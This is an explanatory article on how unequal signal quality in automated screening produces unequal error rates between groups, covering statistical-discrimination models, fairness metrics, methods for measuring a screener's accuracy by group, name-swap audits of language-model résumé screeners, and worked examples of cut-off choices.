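# Unequal signal quality in AI screening: when costly review narrows error gaps between groups

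## Screeners, signals and error rates

AI screening uses an automated system to sort applicants for things such as jobs, loans, university places or insurance payments. The system turns what the organisation knows about a person into a score or a yes-or-no decision, often without any staff member opening the file. The organisation is the principal, the party the screener decides for. It can still review a case itself if it is willing to pay for the staff time.

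Screeners judge some groups less accurately than others. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, repeat an example from Chouldechova and Roth about the SAT, the American college admission test. In the example, majority families hire tutors, and their children sit the exam several times and report only the best score. Minority families do not, so the same score means something different in each group. A classifier that minimises total error will fit the majority, because the majority contributes more cases, and will have a higher error rate for the minority. The practical question is whether an organisation can narrow this gap by paying staff to check some cases.

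Suppose a company wants to hire trainee technicians, and 2,000 people apply. Half of them (group A) went to local colleges whose courses and grades are common in the company's past records. The other half (group B) trained abroad, and the screener's training data had few records like theirs. In each group, 200 people could do the job well.

The company can run the screening in four ways. The cheapest is a common cut-off, which applies one automated pass mark to every applicant with no human check. The second and third keep the cut-off but add some review, a costly second look by staff whose decision replaces the screener's. The company can review files from both groups at the same rate, or it can direct review at group B, where the screener is weakest. The fourth is full review, in which staff decide all 2,000 cases and their mistakes replace the screener's. For review to help group B, two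 separate conditions must hold: the reviewers must learn something about these applicants that the screener did not have, and the company must have a reason to use reviewing time on them.

### Quality plus noise

The standard model of this situation predates the software. It comes from *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972), which set out to explain how an employer who dislikes no group could still treat two groups differently. Phelps compared the employer to a traveller in a strange town choosing between dinner at the hotel and dinner elsewhere. Always eating out will sometimes mean missing a good meal at the hotel, but the rule is still rational if checking the restaurants costs too much and the traveller believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. The theory therefore included the cost of finding out from the start, and this is the cost a principal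 pays for review.

Phelps gave the idea an exact statistical form, which Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated in simpler notation. The employer sees a test score *y* and wants to know the applicant's true quality *q*. The two differ by an error *u*:

y = q + u

The error averages zero and is unrelated to *q*, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Write *a* for the average quality in the applicant's group. The employer's best estimate of *q*, given the score, is then

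estimate of q = (1 − γ) × a + γ × y

where

γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. Gamma (γ) is the reliability of the score, or signal quality, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It runs from 0 to 1. With no noise, γ is 1 and the estimate equals the score. If the score is pure noise, γ is 0 and the employer's best estimate for each person is the group average.

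Suppose the average is 50 in both groups, and reliability is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. An applicant from group A who scores 70 gets an estimate of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66. An applicant from group B with the same score gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58. The order reverses for scores below the average, so a score of 30 gives an estimate of 34 in group A and 42 in group B.

This pull towards the average can arise without prejudice. A high score can come from high ability or from luck, and people of middling ability are far more common than people of very high ability. Someone who scores 70 is therefore more likely to have a true ability of 60 and good luck than a true ability of 80 and bad luck. The noisier the test, the more of a high score is likely to be luck.

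Aigner and Cain also do the calculation starting from true quality rather than the score, which is more useful for thinking about errors. A person whose true quality is 70 scores 70 on average, whichever group they come from, so the average estimate is again 66 in group A and 58 in group B. Estimates are too low for able people and too high for weak people, and both errors are larger in the badly measured group.

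A noisier signal is a different problem from a biased one. If applicants who trained abroad score five points too low at every level of quality, a company that knows this can add five points. Aigner and Cain cover this kind of bias in a footnote, because a constant shortfall doesn't change the score's reliability. Adding points doesn't fix noise, because it would raise group B's strong and weak applicants equally. The company can only tell them apart by getting more information about each applicant.

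In the model, the variance of *q* that remains once the score is known is Var(q) × (1 − γ). With a variance of 100 in both groups, that leaves 20 in group A and 60 in group B. This difference is a strong reason to send the reviewers to group B if they can detect what the screener missed. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, study firms that must pay for each interview and face two equally skilled groups, with interviews less informative about one than the other. Some firms interview only the group for which interviews are more informative, and none interview only the other.

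Noise does not by itself lower a group's average estimate, since the over- and underestimates cancel. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, therefore separates discrimination at the individual level, where two people with the same score get different estimates, from discrimination at the group level, where equally productive groups fare differently on average. Aigner and Cain counted only group-level discrimination as economic discrimination, so they denied that Phelps's model described any. They also disliked his main case, in which ability varied more among Black workers and the test was therefore *more* reliable for them, and they cited evidence that the SAT predicted college grades less well for Black students. Phelps treats the noisier score, which is the case that fits AI screening, only in a short "further case" at the end of his three-page paper.

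The overestimates and underestimates cancel out if an employer pays each worker the estimated value, but not if a screener accepts or rejects workers using a pass mark. Low scorers in group B gain nothing from a generous estimate because they still fall below the mark, while high scorers whose estimates the formula lowers can lose a place. Aigner and Cain call this the selection-truncation model. They illustrate it with an extreme case in which a test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, and an employer hires only workers whose estimated value is above the overall average. The employer hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

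Patty and Penn give a milder example with the same outcome. Half the men and half the women are qualified. Four in five men who pass the test are qualified, compared with three in five women who pass. The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 2 from an unqualified one, so hiring is worthwhile only if the chance of qualification is at least two thirds. The employer therefore hires every man who passes and no women, even though it has no preference between men and women.

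Scarce places increase the disadvantage of the group measured less reliably. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a tournament model by Cornell and Welch in which the candidates with the highest estimates get the places. Estimates for the better-measured group spread more widely, so that group supplies most of the very high ones. As the number of candidates per place grows, the probability that the better-measured group takes every place approaches one. The paper also describes a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they apply. The best investment is proportional to reliability, so with reliabilities of 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, group B would invest half as much despite starting with the same endowments.

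All of this applies when the pass mark is set on the *estimate*. A pass mark on the raw score has different effects, because noise spreads raw scores out, whereas the formula pulls estimates closer together. A badly measured group can therefore have a lower acceptance rate than other groups, a higher one or the same one, depending on how the company sets up the screener.

### Counting the errors

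Mistakes are easier to count if we replace the continuous scale with two categories, qualified and unqualified. Each applicant is also either accepted or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Computer scientists call the two-by-two table of these outcomes a confusion matrix, and every measure below is a ratio of its entries. Suppose the company's screener produces these results under a common cut-off.

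| | How to count it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified and accepted | | 160 | 120 |
| Qualified but rejected | | 40 | 80 |
| Unqualified but accepted | | 40 | 80 |
| Unqualified and rejected | | 760 | 720 |
| Selection rate | accepted ÷ all applicants | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | qualified but rejected ÷ all qualified | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | unqualified but accepted ÷ all unqualified | 5% | 10% |
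| Precision | qualified and accepted ÷ all accepted | 80% | 60% |

A qualified applicant from group B is twice as likely to be rejected as a qualified applicant from group A, and an unqualified applicant from group B is twice as likely to be accepted as an unqualified one from group A. A company that looked only at selection rates would miss this, because it accepts 200 people from each group. In group B, 40 more qualified people are rejected than in group A, but 40 more unqualified people are accepted, so the total is the same. Equality of selection rates, which the fairness literature calls demographic parity or statistical parity, is therefore a weak test. Patty and Penn point out that a rule can pass it while ignoring the applicants' data altogether.

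Overall accuracy is not a much better guide. The screener decides correctly for 92% of group A and 84% of group B, but rejecting everyone would be correct 80% of the time.

An error gap is always a gap in a particular rate. Here it is 20 percentage points in false negatives, 5 points in false positives and 20 points in precision. Group B has 40 more false negatives than group A and also 40 more false positives, but the false negative gap is larger in percentage points because each group has 200 qualified applicants and 800 unqualified ones. A report that review "cut the gap by five points" could therefore mean that the company removed a quarter of the gap in false negatives or precision, or the whole gap in false positives.

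People with different stakes also care about different measures. Patty and Penn observe that a qualified applicant may care most about the chance that qualified people get the job, which is 100% minus the false negative rate, while the firm may care most about precision, the share of its hires who are qualified. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, a later paper, Patty and Penn (2023) tie this difference to timing. Equal error rates are a form of fairness before the decision, when people want to know what their own conduct or ability will earn them. Equal precision is a form of fairness afterwards, because two people who got the same decision are equally likely to deserve it, whatever their group.

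### When the measures cannot all agree

One might hope to equalise everything at once. Usually that is impossible, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes down the identity that ties the measures together. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

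For group B that is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10, as in the table, and for group A the same calculation gives 0.05. If a third group has 400 qualified applicants out of 1,000, and the same precision (80%) and false negative rate (20%) as group A, the screener must accept 320 qualified and 80 unqualified people. The false positive rate is then 80/600, or 13.3%, against 5% in group A. This difference follows from the base rate, not from worse screening of the third group.

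Chouldechova's own case was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both claims were right, because 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the Florida data behind the dispute reoffended within two years, and when base rates differ that much, a tool with equal precision for both groups cannot also have equal error rates.

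Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They consider three requirements. Scores should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% turn out to have the property in question. The average score among people who have the property should be the same in both groups, and so should the average among people who lack it. All three requirements can be met only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can be met approximately only if one of those conditions approximately holds.

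The company's two groups have the same base rate, 20%, so neither result excuses its screener or rules out equal treatment. The obstacle is the unequal quality of the signals. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can be met when base rates are equal, but they do so by giving everyone the same score. The company could copy that by discarding what it knows about group A, but this would help no one in group B.

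Patty and Penn work out a case of this kind, with equal base rates and unequal signals. Their test has three results. One proves that the applicant is qualified, one proves the opposite, and the middle one gives no information. Qualified and unqualified people have the same probability φ (phi) of getting a clear result. The employer hires everyone with a clear good result, rejects everyone with a clear bad one, and can choose only what share *d* of people with middle results to hire. It therefore hires a share φ + d(1 − φ) of qualified people and rejects a share 1 − d(1 − φ) of unqualified people. These two rates add up to 1 + φ, whatever *d* is. If φ is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, the sums are 1.8 and 1.5, so no choice of *d* for either group can make both rates match. Nor can the employer make both its acceptances and its rejections equally likely to be correct across the two groups.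 Changing how it treats unclear cases trades one kind of error for the other, so to reduce both it needs a test that gives more women a clear result.

### The objection to comparing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think that comparing error rates is a poor way to look for unfairness. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it improves the estimate, and to apply one threshold to everybody. If mistakes are equally harmful whoever suffers them, this rule gives the best decision for each person on the available evidence. It will still produce different error rates in groups with different distributions of risk, because an error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold. Economists call the resulting distortion the problem of infra-marginality.

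Suppose a company screens two groups of 1,000 applicants. In the first, 500 people have a 90% chance of doing the job well and 500 have a 10% chance. In the second, 500 have a 60% chance and 500 have a 40% chance. The company knows these chances exactly and accepts everyone above 50%. Both groups have 500 qualified people on average and face the same standard, but the false negative rate is 10% in the first group and 40% in the second. To close that gap by moving thresholds, the company would have to accept people it correctly thinks are more likely to fail than succeed, or reject people it correctly thinks are very likely to succeed. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments can harm members of every group.

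This is a strong argument against moving thresholds. It is a weaker argument against treating the gap as evidence that something is wrong, because Corbett-Davies and Goel define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome *given the features the decision-maker can see*. The people at 60% and 40% may be hard cases by nature. But a low-quality signal also produces a cluster of middling estimates, so they may instead be a mixture of excellent and hopeless applicants whose files contain nothing that tells them apart. In that case, a work sample would move them towards 90% and 10%.

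Their own discussion of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, makes the same point. A bank that scores applicants on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, can have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people. The remedy is to use the missing information. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this reading with a theorem that, for well-behaved data and a given threshold, a more accurate classifier has less of an infra-marginality problem, within a margin of error. The result holds for each group separately. The objection therefore loses force as the principal learns more about the people it is deciding on. But a difference in error rates still cannot prove, on its own, that the screener's signal is poor for one group, so the principal has to measure signal quality directly.

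### Which error does the harm

For jobs and loans, false negatives are usually the main concern. A qualified applicant who is rejected loses the wage or the credit, and the principal may never learn of the mistake because it does not see how rejected applicants would have done. False positives mainly hurt the principal, but Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a borrower who defaults also pays fees and finds later credit harder to get.

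Fraud detection reverses this. A positive decision there is a flag for suspected fraud, so a false positive is an honest claimant who is flagged. Chouldechova shows how to convert a gap in false positive rates into a gap in harm. When a flag brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between innocent people in two groups equals that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If a flag delays a payment by 60 days, and the screener flags 10% of honest claimants in one group and 5% in another, honest claimants in the first group wait three days longer on average. Only the flagged claimants bear this delay, and each of them waits the full 60 extra days.

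Which error harms the person being judged depends on how the organisation uses the decision. Some American courts use risk scores to set bail or sentences, where a wrong high-risk label hurts the defendant. The federal courts' Post Conviction Risk Assessment is meant to steer people towards support, so a wrong *low*-risk label deprives them of help. The organisation may also rank the errors in the opposite order from the people it judges. A defendant has more to lose from a wrong high-risk label, but Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling someone high-risk.

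In the hiring case, the 20-point gap in false negatives matters most. The 5-point gap in false positives should be read alongside it, because a company could shrink the false-negative gap simply by passing more group B applicants, which would widen the false-positive gap.

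## Measuring how well the screener reads each group

The hiring company's 20-point gap in false negatives could come from noise in group B's scores, bias in those scores, or a smaller share of qualified people in group B. The company needs to know which, because review can help with noise, but adding points is enough to correct a known bias. A difference in the share of qualified people is not a flaw in the screener.

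To tell the causes apart, the company needs a sample of past applicants with each person's group, score and a later measure of their quality, such as a work test after six months. It then fits a separate straight line for each group, predicting quality from score. The slope is the increase in predicted quality for each extra point of score, and the intercept is the predicted quality at a score of zero. The company should also check the residuals (how far applicants' actual quality is from the line) and ranking accuracy (how often the better of two applicants has the higher score).

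### What each cause looks like

Suppose again that group A has an average quality of 50, a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.8. The table compares it with three versions of group B, each with one thing changed.

| | Group A | B with reliability 0.4 | B with scores 5 points too low | B with average quality of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Average quality | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
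| Slope | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Intercept | 10 | 30 | 14 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of residuals | 4.5 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Better of two applicants scores higher | 85% | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| Average quality of people who score 70 | 66 | 58 | 70 | 65 |
| Average quality of people who score 30 | 34 | 42 | 38 | 33 |

The last two rows are points on a calibration curve, which plots the average outcome at each score. Noise flattens group B's curve, so it crosses group A's. Bias shifts group B's curve up without changing its slope, so at every score, group B applicants are on average four points better than group A applicants. Bias does not affect ranking within group B, because it takes five points from everyone in the group.

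The lower base rate can look like a bias in group B's favour, even though the screener measures everyone equally well. People who score 70 have an average quality of 65 in group B and 66 in group A, because the best estimate for each person is pulled towards their own group's average. Fitting a line that predicts score from quality, rather than quality from score, avoids this confusion. With an accurate measure of quality, that line is the same for group A and the group with the lower base rate, and five points lower for the group with biased scores. The standard deviation of its residuals also measures the noise directly, and is 5 in group A and 12.2 in the noisier group.

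Checking calibration alone can miss noise in the signal. Many screeners report an estimate of quality that is already shrunk towards the group average. The slope of quality on that estimate is then 1 in both groups, so both calibration curves look perfect. The group with the noisier signal still has larger residuals, less accurate rankings and estimates that are closer together.

Low reliability also doesn't always mean reviewers have much to find, because reliability falls when a group's members are more alike, even if measurement error stays the same. If group B had group A's measurement error but a quality variance of 25 instead of 100, its reliability would be only 0.5. But the variance left unexplained would be 12.5, less than group A's 20.

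Personnel psychologists, who compare job test scores with later performance, have names for these patterns. Differential validity means that scores correlate more strongly with performance in one group than in another. In the table, the correlation is 0.63 in the noisier group and 0.89 in group A. Differential prediction means that the groups need different lines to predict performance from scores. It can occur even when validity is equal, as when one group's scores are five points too low. Aigner and Cain cited evidence of differential validity, that the SAT predicted college grades less well for Black students.

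### Noise in credit scores

Lending offers better data than hiring because credit bureaus keep tracking applicants after lenders reject them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit reports on 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017 to test whether VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicts default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low income as the bottom quarter of estimated incomes. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they measured whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on some other debt, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years of applying.

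Blattner and Nelson measured ranking accuracy mainly by the area under the curve, or AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants. The share of variation in default risk that the score explained was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income applicants. The slope of default on score was also flatter for both groups, as expected if their scores were noisier. In simulations, Blattner and Nelson showed that noise alone can produce the different calibration curves when the groups' underlying default risks differ. Earlier researchers had often read those differences as a sign of bias.

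To test whether a better model would fix the problem, they trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. Fitting a separate model for each group made almost no difference to the accuracy gap, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight in training. The credit files mattered more. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the make-up of the files accounted for roughly half of the accuracy gap. Most of the rest was among people with no past default, perhaps because their incomes were less stable and a first default was harder to foresee.

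A reviewer who rereads the same thin file has little to add. In an economic model of mortgage lending fitted to the data, the noise in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants'. Giving both groups equally precise scores raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points and closed about half of the approval gap. For low-income applicants the gain was only 0.8 points, because better information also revealed more loans that lenders should have refused. Removing everything lenders knew besides the credit score widened the gap in mistaken rejections, so the extra information lenders already collect was helping the groups with noisier scores.

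### When only accepted people have outcomes

Most organisations are less able than a credit bureau to measure how well their screener reads each group. The hiring company sees how its 400 recruits perform, but not how the 1,600 people it turned down would have performed. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Measuring quality only among the people hired distorts some measures more than others. Suppose the company hires the top-scoring fifth of each group. Recruits' scores are much closer together than applicants' scores, so the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.89 to 0.68 in group A and from 0.63 to 0.36 in the noisier group B. Psychologists call this range restriction. If the company accepts a smaller share of one group, range restriction alone can make the scores seem less valid for that group. Selection does not distort the slope or the residuals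 from a regression of quality on score, provided that the company selected on the score alone.

Estimates of signal quality no longer hold if recruiters also used information that is not in the data. Someone with a low score who was hired anyway probably had something else in their favour, so low scorers who were hired perform better than low scorers in general. This flattens the line relating performance to score. If recruiters made more of these exceptions for group B, its signal would look noisier than it is.

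Statistical corrections for missing data usually assume that everyone had some chance of acceptance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption rarely holds here, since there are people whom every human decision-maker would reject. Reweighting the data on accepted people cannot show how the people everyone rejects would have done.

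The cleanest remedy is to accept some people at random. In the company's example, 5% of rejected applicants in group A and 10% in group B are qualified. If the company hired 100 rejected applicants from each group, it would expect about 15 good technicians and 185 bad ones. A paid trial day or a work sample would cost much less, though it would measure quality less fully. The company could also sample more heavily just below the pass mark, where a mistaken hire is less likely, as long as everyone has some chance of selection and the analysis corrects for the unequal chances.

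Differences in leniency between decision-makers offer a way to avoid deliberate bad hires. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used this method on 595,186 bail cases and 268 judges in New York City. The courts assigned judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released everybody, the share of that judge's defendants who missed court or were rearrested would be the true rate for all defendants. No judge did, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

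An estimated 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, meaning they would miss court or be rearrested. An algorithm trained on released defendants recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points, so differing base rates explained only about a quarter of it. By these estimates, the algorithm would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49% of the Black defendants who would. Its recommendations were also more strongly correlated with true misconduct potential for Black defendants, which is evidence against a noisier signal being the cause of the gap.

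Correcting for selective labels changed the estimated gap by only 1.2 points, but this is less reassuring for the hiring company because it would have to extend the line much further. New York's judges released 73% of defendants, whereas a company that hires 20% of applicants would have to extend the line across most of the range. The company would also need several recruiters with different standards and a random way of dividing files between them, because a single automated cut-off provides no variation in standards.

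The correction can matter more for the predictions themselves. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than it gave white defendants with the same misconduct potential. This was partly because inputs such as past felony convictions were more common among Black defendants at the same level of potential. Removing these differences from the inputs and correcting for the missing outcomes eliminated the gap in risk scores and cut the mean squared prediction error by 12.1%.

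### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. But a rearrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant did, and a performance rating depends on the supervisor. Suppose the screener scores group B five points too low, and supervisors also rate group B five points too low. The average score and the average rating are then both 45, the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is 9. These are the figures in the last column of the table, so the company would conclude that group B was less able and that the screener was fine.

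An experiment in *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) shows how such an error passes from one decision to the next. People acting as recruiters made wage offers to workers after seeing their results on a task, and people acting as hiring managers then saw only each worker's gender and the recruiter's offer. Men and women performed equally well, but recruiters offered women less. Managers treated men and women with the same earlier offer almost alike, but women still ended up with lower offers because managers relied on the recruiters' biased offers. In a second experiment, managers saw a worker's performance only if a recruiter had hired that worker. Recruiters hired fewer of the able women, which reduced the quality of the signal managers had about them, so managers hired fewer of them too.

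Random error in the outcome does less damage because it adds to the residuals and lowers the correlation but leaves the slope of outcome on score unchanged on average. If group B's residuals are larger but its slope is the same as group A's, the company should check whether supervisors know group B's work less well. Having two supervisors rate the same people independently would show how much they disagree. It would not reveal a prejudice they share. To detect that, the company needs a measure that doesn't depend on opinion, such as output, error counts or a test marked without names. Such measures cost more and cover less of the job. Sometimes extra data doesn't help. Blattner and Nelson suspected that credit bureaus were missing defaults to payday lenders, but adding records from a bureau that covers them left the accuracy gap unchanged.

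### Changing only the name

Outside researchers rarely have outcome data for the large language models that companies now use to read résumés, so they have borrowed a method from field experiments. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A name-swap audit applies this method to a model by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the results.

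Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each, based on real job postings, and asked whether to offer a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a racial difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

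These audits are good at finding a shift in the average, because the résumés are identical and any consistent difference must come from the name, but they are much worse at finding noise. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 pairs (15%), and most of those differences cancelled out in the average. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a distinction from an earlier benchmark, JobFair, between "level" bias, which moves the average, and "spread" bias, which changes the distribution around it. An audit that reports only average gaps measures level bias but not spread bias.

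Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a screening process that would pass such an audit. They had four models write nearly a million short summaries of résumés, each under eight names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. Two of those models then scored the candidates. When GPT-4o-mini scored candidates from the one sentence assessing their fit for the job, it showed no significant difference between groups. Yet changing the name moved the score of the same résumé by at least two points out of ten in 14% of cases, compared with 5.4% when the model read the résumé itself.

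Much of this instability has little to do with names. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference to the wording, running the same name twice also made an unusually large difference. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times. On average, 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's top-five shortlist and 30% of GPT-6 Luna's changed from run to run. Changing names or stated demographics altered the shortlists by similar amounts. An auditor therefore has to run each résumé several times under the *same* name before attributing a difference to the name. The auditor can then check whether repeated scores vary more for one group's names than for the other's.

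Even this would miss the hiring company's problem. Its screener reads group B badly because it cannot interpret foreign transcripts, and swapping the name does not change the transcript. Putting a group B name on a résumé from a local college may not change the score at all. Bohren and colleagues point out that, in general, audits of this kind cannot detect discrimination that works through the rest of the file, including differences in how informative the file is.

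A closer test needs résumés of known quality. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, started from 186 job descriptions and generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had plus further relevant qualifications. They counted how often a model picked the better candidate, and proposed comparing the mistakes across demographic groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 96% of the time on average, and many models fell short of 95%. This method avoids using human ratings as the benchmark, which they criticise because raters may be wrong or biased. But the same process generated the résumés for every group, so the test leaves out real differences between the groups' files. The company could adapt it by taking real résumés from both groups, removing a required qualification from each, and checking whether the screener detects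 the change as often in group B as in group A.

### How many cases are enough

Group B is often small, which can make the estimates very uncertain. With 200 qualified applicants in each group, the company's 20-point gap in false negatives has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points. If group B had only 20 qualified applicants, the interval would run from about −2 to 42 points, so the company could not rule out a gap of zero.

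A graded measure of quality gives more information per person than a yes-or-no outcome. In the worked example, 25 people from each group are enough to estimate the difference between slopes of 0.8 and 0.4 to within about 0.25. Real differences are usually smaller and need larger samples. Random acceptance needs especially large samples. If the company randomly accepted 100 rejected applicants from each group, and 10% of one group and 5% of the other were qualified, it could estimate the difference only to within about seven percentage points.

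In a name-swap audit, generating more résumés does not make up for having few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a 35–59% chance of detecting a modest effect of national origin, and dropping a single name reversed the direction of an origin effect in 13 of 16 runs. Readers often cannot tell from published work how uncertain a result is. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that 21 of 28 sets of results on hiring tools gave a single figure with no measure of uncertainty.

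A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the screener reads both groups equally well. The company should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes a gap of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for rankings, with a limit of 0.067 places. They could rule out a penalty that large against Black applicants in hiring, but their data for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule one out.

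## Working out the errors that one automated cut-off causes

Once the company knows how noisy the scores are in each group, it can predict the errors of a common cut-off before it accepts anyone. In the simplest case, two groups differ only in noise. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution in both groups, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that someone of quality 2 is better than about 98% of applicants. Scores are right on average, but the noise has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. Reliability is then 1/1.25 = 0.8 in group A and 1/2 = 0.5 in group B. The figures based on these assumptions are illustrations, not results from a published study.

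### Cutting the raw score

The company could ignore group membership and accept everyone who scores above 1.5. A score is quality plus noise, so its variance is 1.25 in group A and 2 in group B, and its standard deviation is 1.12 in group A and 1.41 in group B. With Φ standing for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, the share of a group that passes is

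selection rate = 1 − Φ(cut-off / standard deviation of scores)

The cut-off is 1.5/1.12 = 1.34 standard deviations above the average in group A and 1.5/1.41 = 1.06 in group B. The company therefore accepts 9.0% of group A and 14.4% of group B.

For a particular person, quality is fixed and only the noise is uncertain:

chance of passing = Φ((quality − cut-off) / standard deviation of noise)

Someone of quality 2 fails only if noise lowers their score by more than 0.5 points. That is one standard deviation of noise in group A but half of one in group B, so this person passes 84% of the time in group A and 69% of the time in group B. Someone of quality 0.5 passes only if noise raises their score by at least 1 point, which happens 2% of the time in group A and 16% of the time in group B.

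Group B has the higher selection rate, but its extra places go to people who scored well by luck, and its strongest members are less likely to be selected than equally strong members of group A.

### Cutting the best estimate

A company that knows the reliabilities can pull each score towards the average before it decides. Since the average here is 0, the best estimate of quality is 0.8 times the score in group A and 0.5 times the score in group B. If the company accepts everyone whose estimate is above 1, an applicant needs a score of 1/0.8 = 1.25 in group A and 1/0.5 = 2 in group B. Those scores are 1.12 and 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so the company accepts 13.2% of group A and 7.9% of group B.

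Someone of quality 1.5 in group A passes unless bad luck takes off more than 0.25 points, so they have a 69% chance of passing. Someone of the same quality in group B needs at least 0.5 points of good luck and has a 31% chance.

To count errors, the company has to define who is qualified. In the table, anyone with a quality above 1 is qualified, and 15.9% of each group meets that standard.

| | Raw score above 1.5: A | Raw score above 1.5: B | Estimate above 1: A | Estimate above 1: B |
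|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 9.0% | 14.4% | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| False negative rate | 51% | 50% | 36% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 1.4% | 7.7% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Precision | 86% | 55% | 78% | 66% |
| Average quality of people accepted | 1.61 | 1.11 | 1.45 | 1.32 |

With the cut-off on the estimate, almost all the damage to group B is in false negatives. With the cut-off on the raw score, the damage is in false positives, and the two groups' false negative rates are nearly the same because two effects offset each other. Qualified people with a quality between 1 and 1.5 need upward noise to score above 1.5, and they pass more often in group B because its scores are noisier. For people with a quality above 1.5, noise is more likely to hurt than help, so group B does worse. If the company counted only people above 1.5 as qualified, the false negative rates would be 25% in group A and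 34% in group B. An audit that reports a single false negative gap can therefore miss a large difference in signal quality, depending on where the cut-off lies relative to the standard for being qualified.

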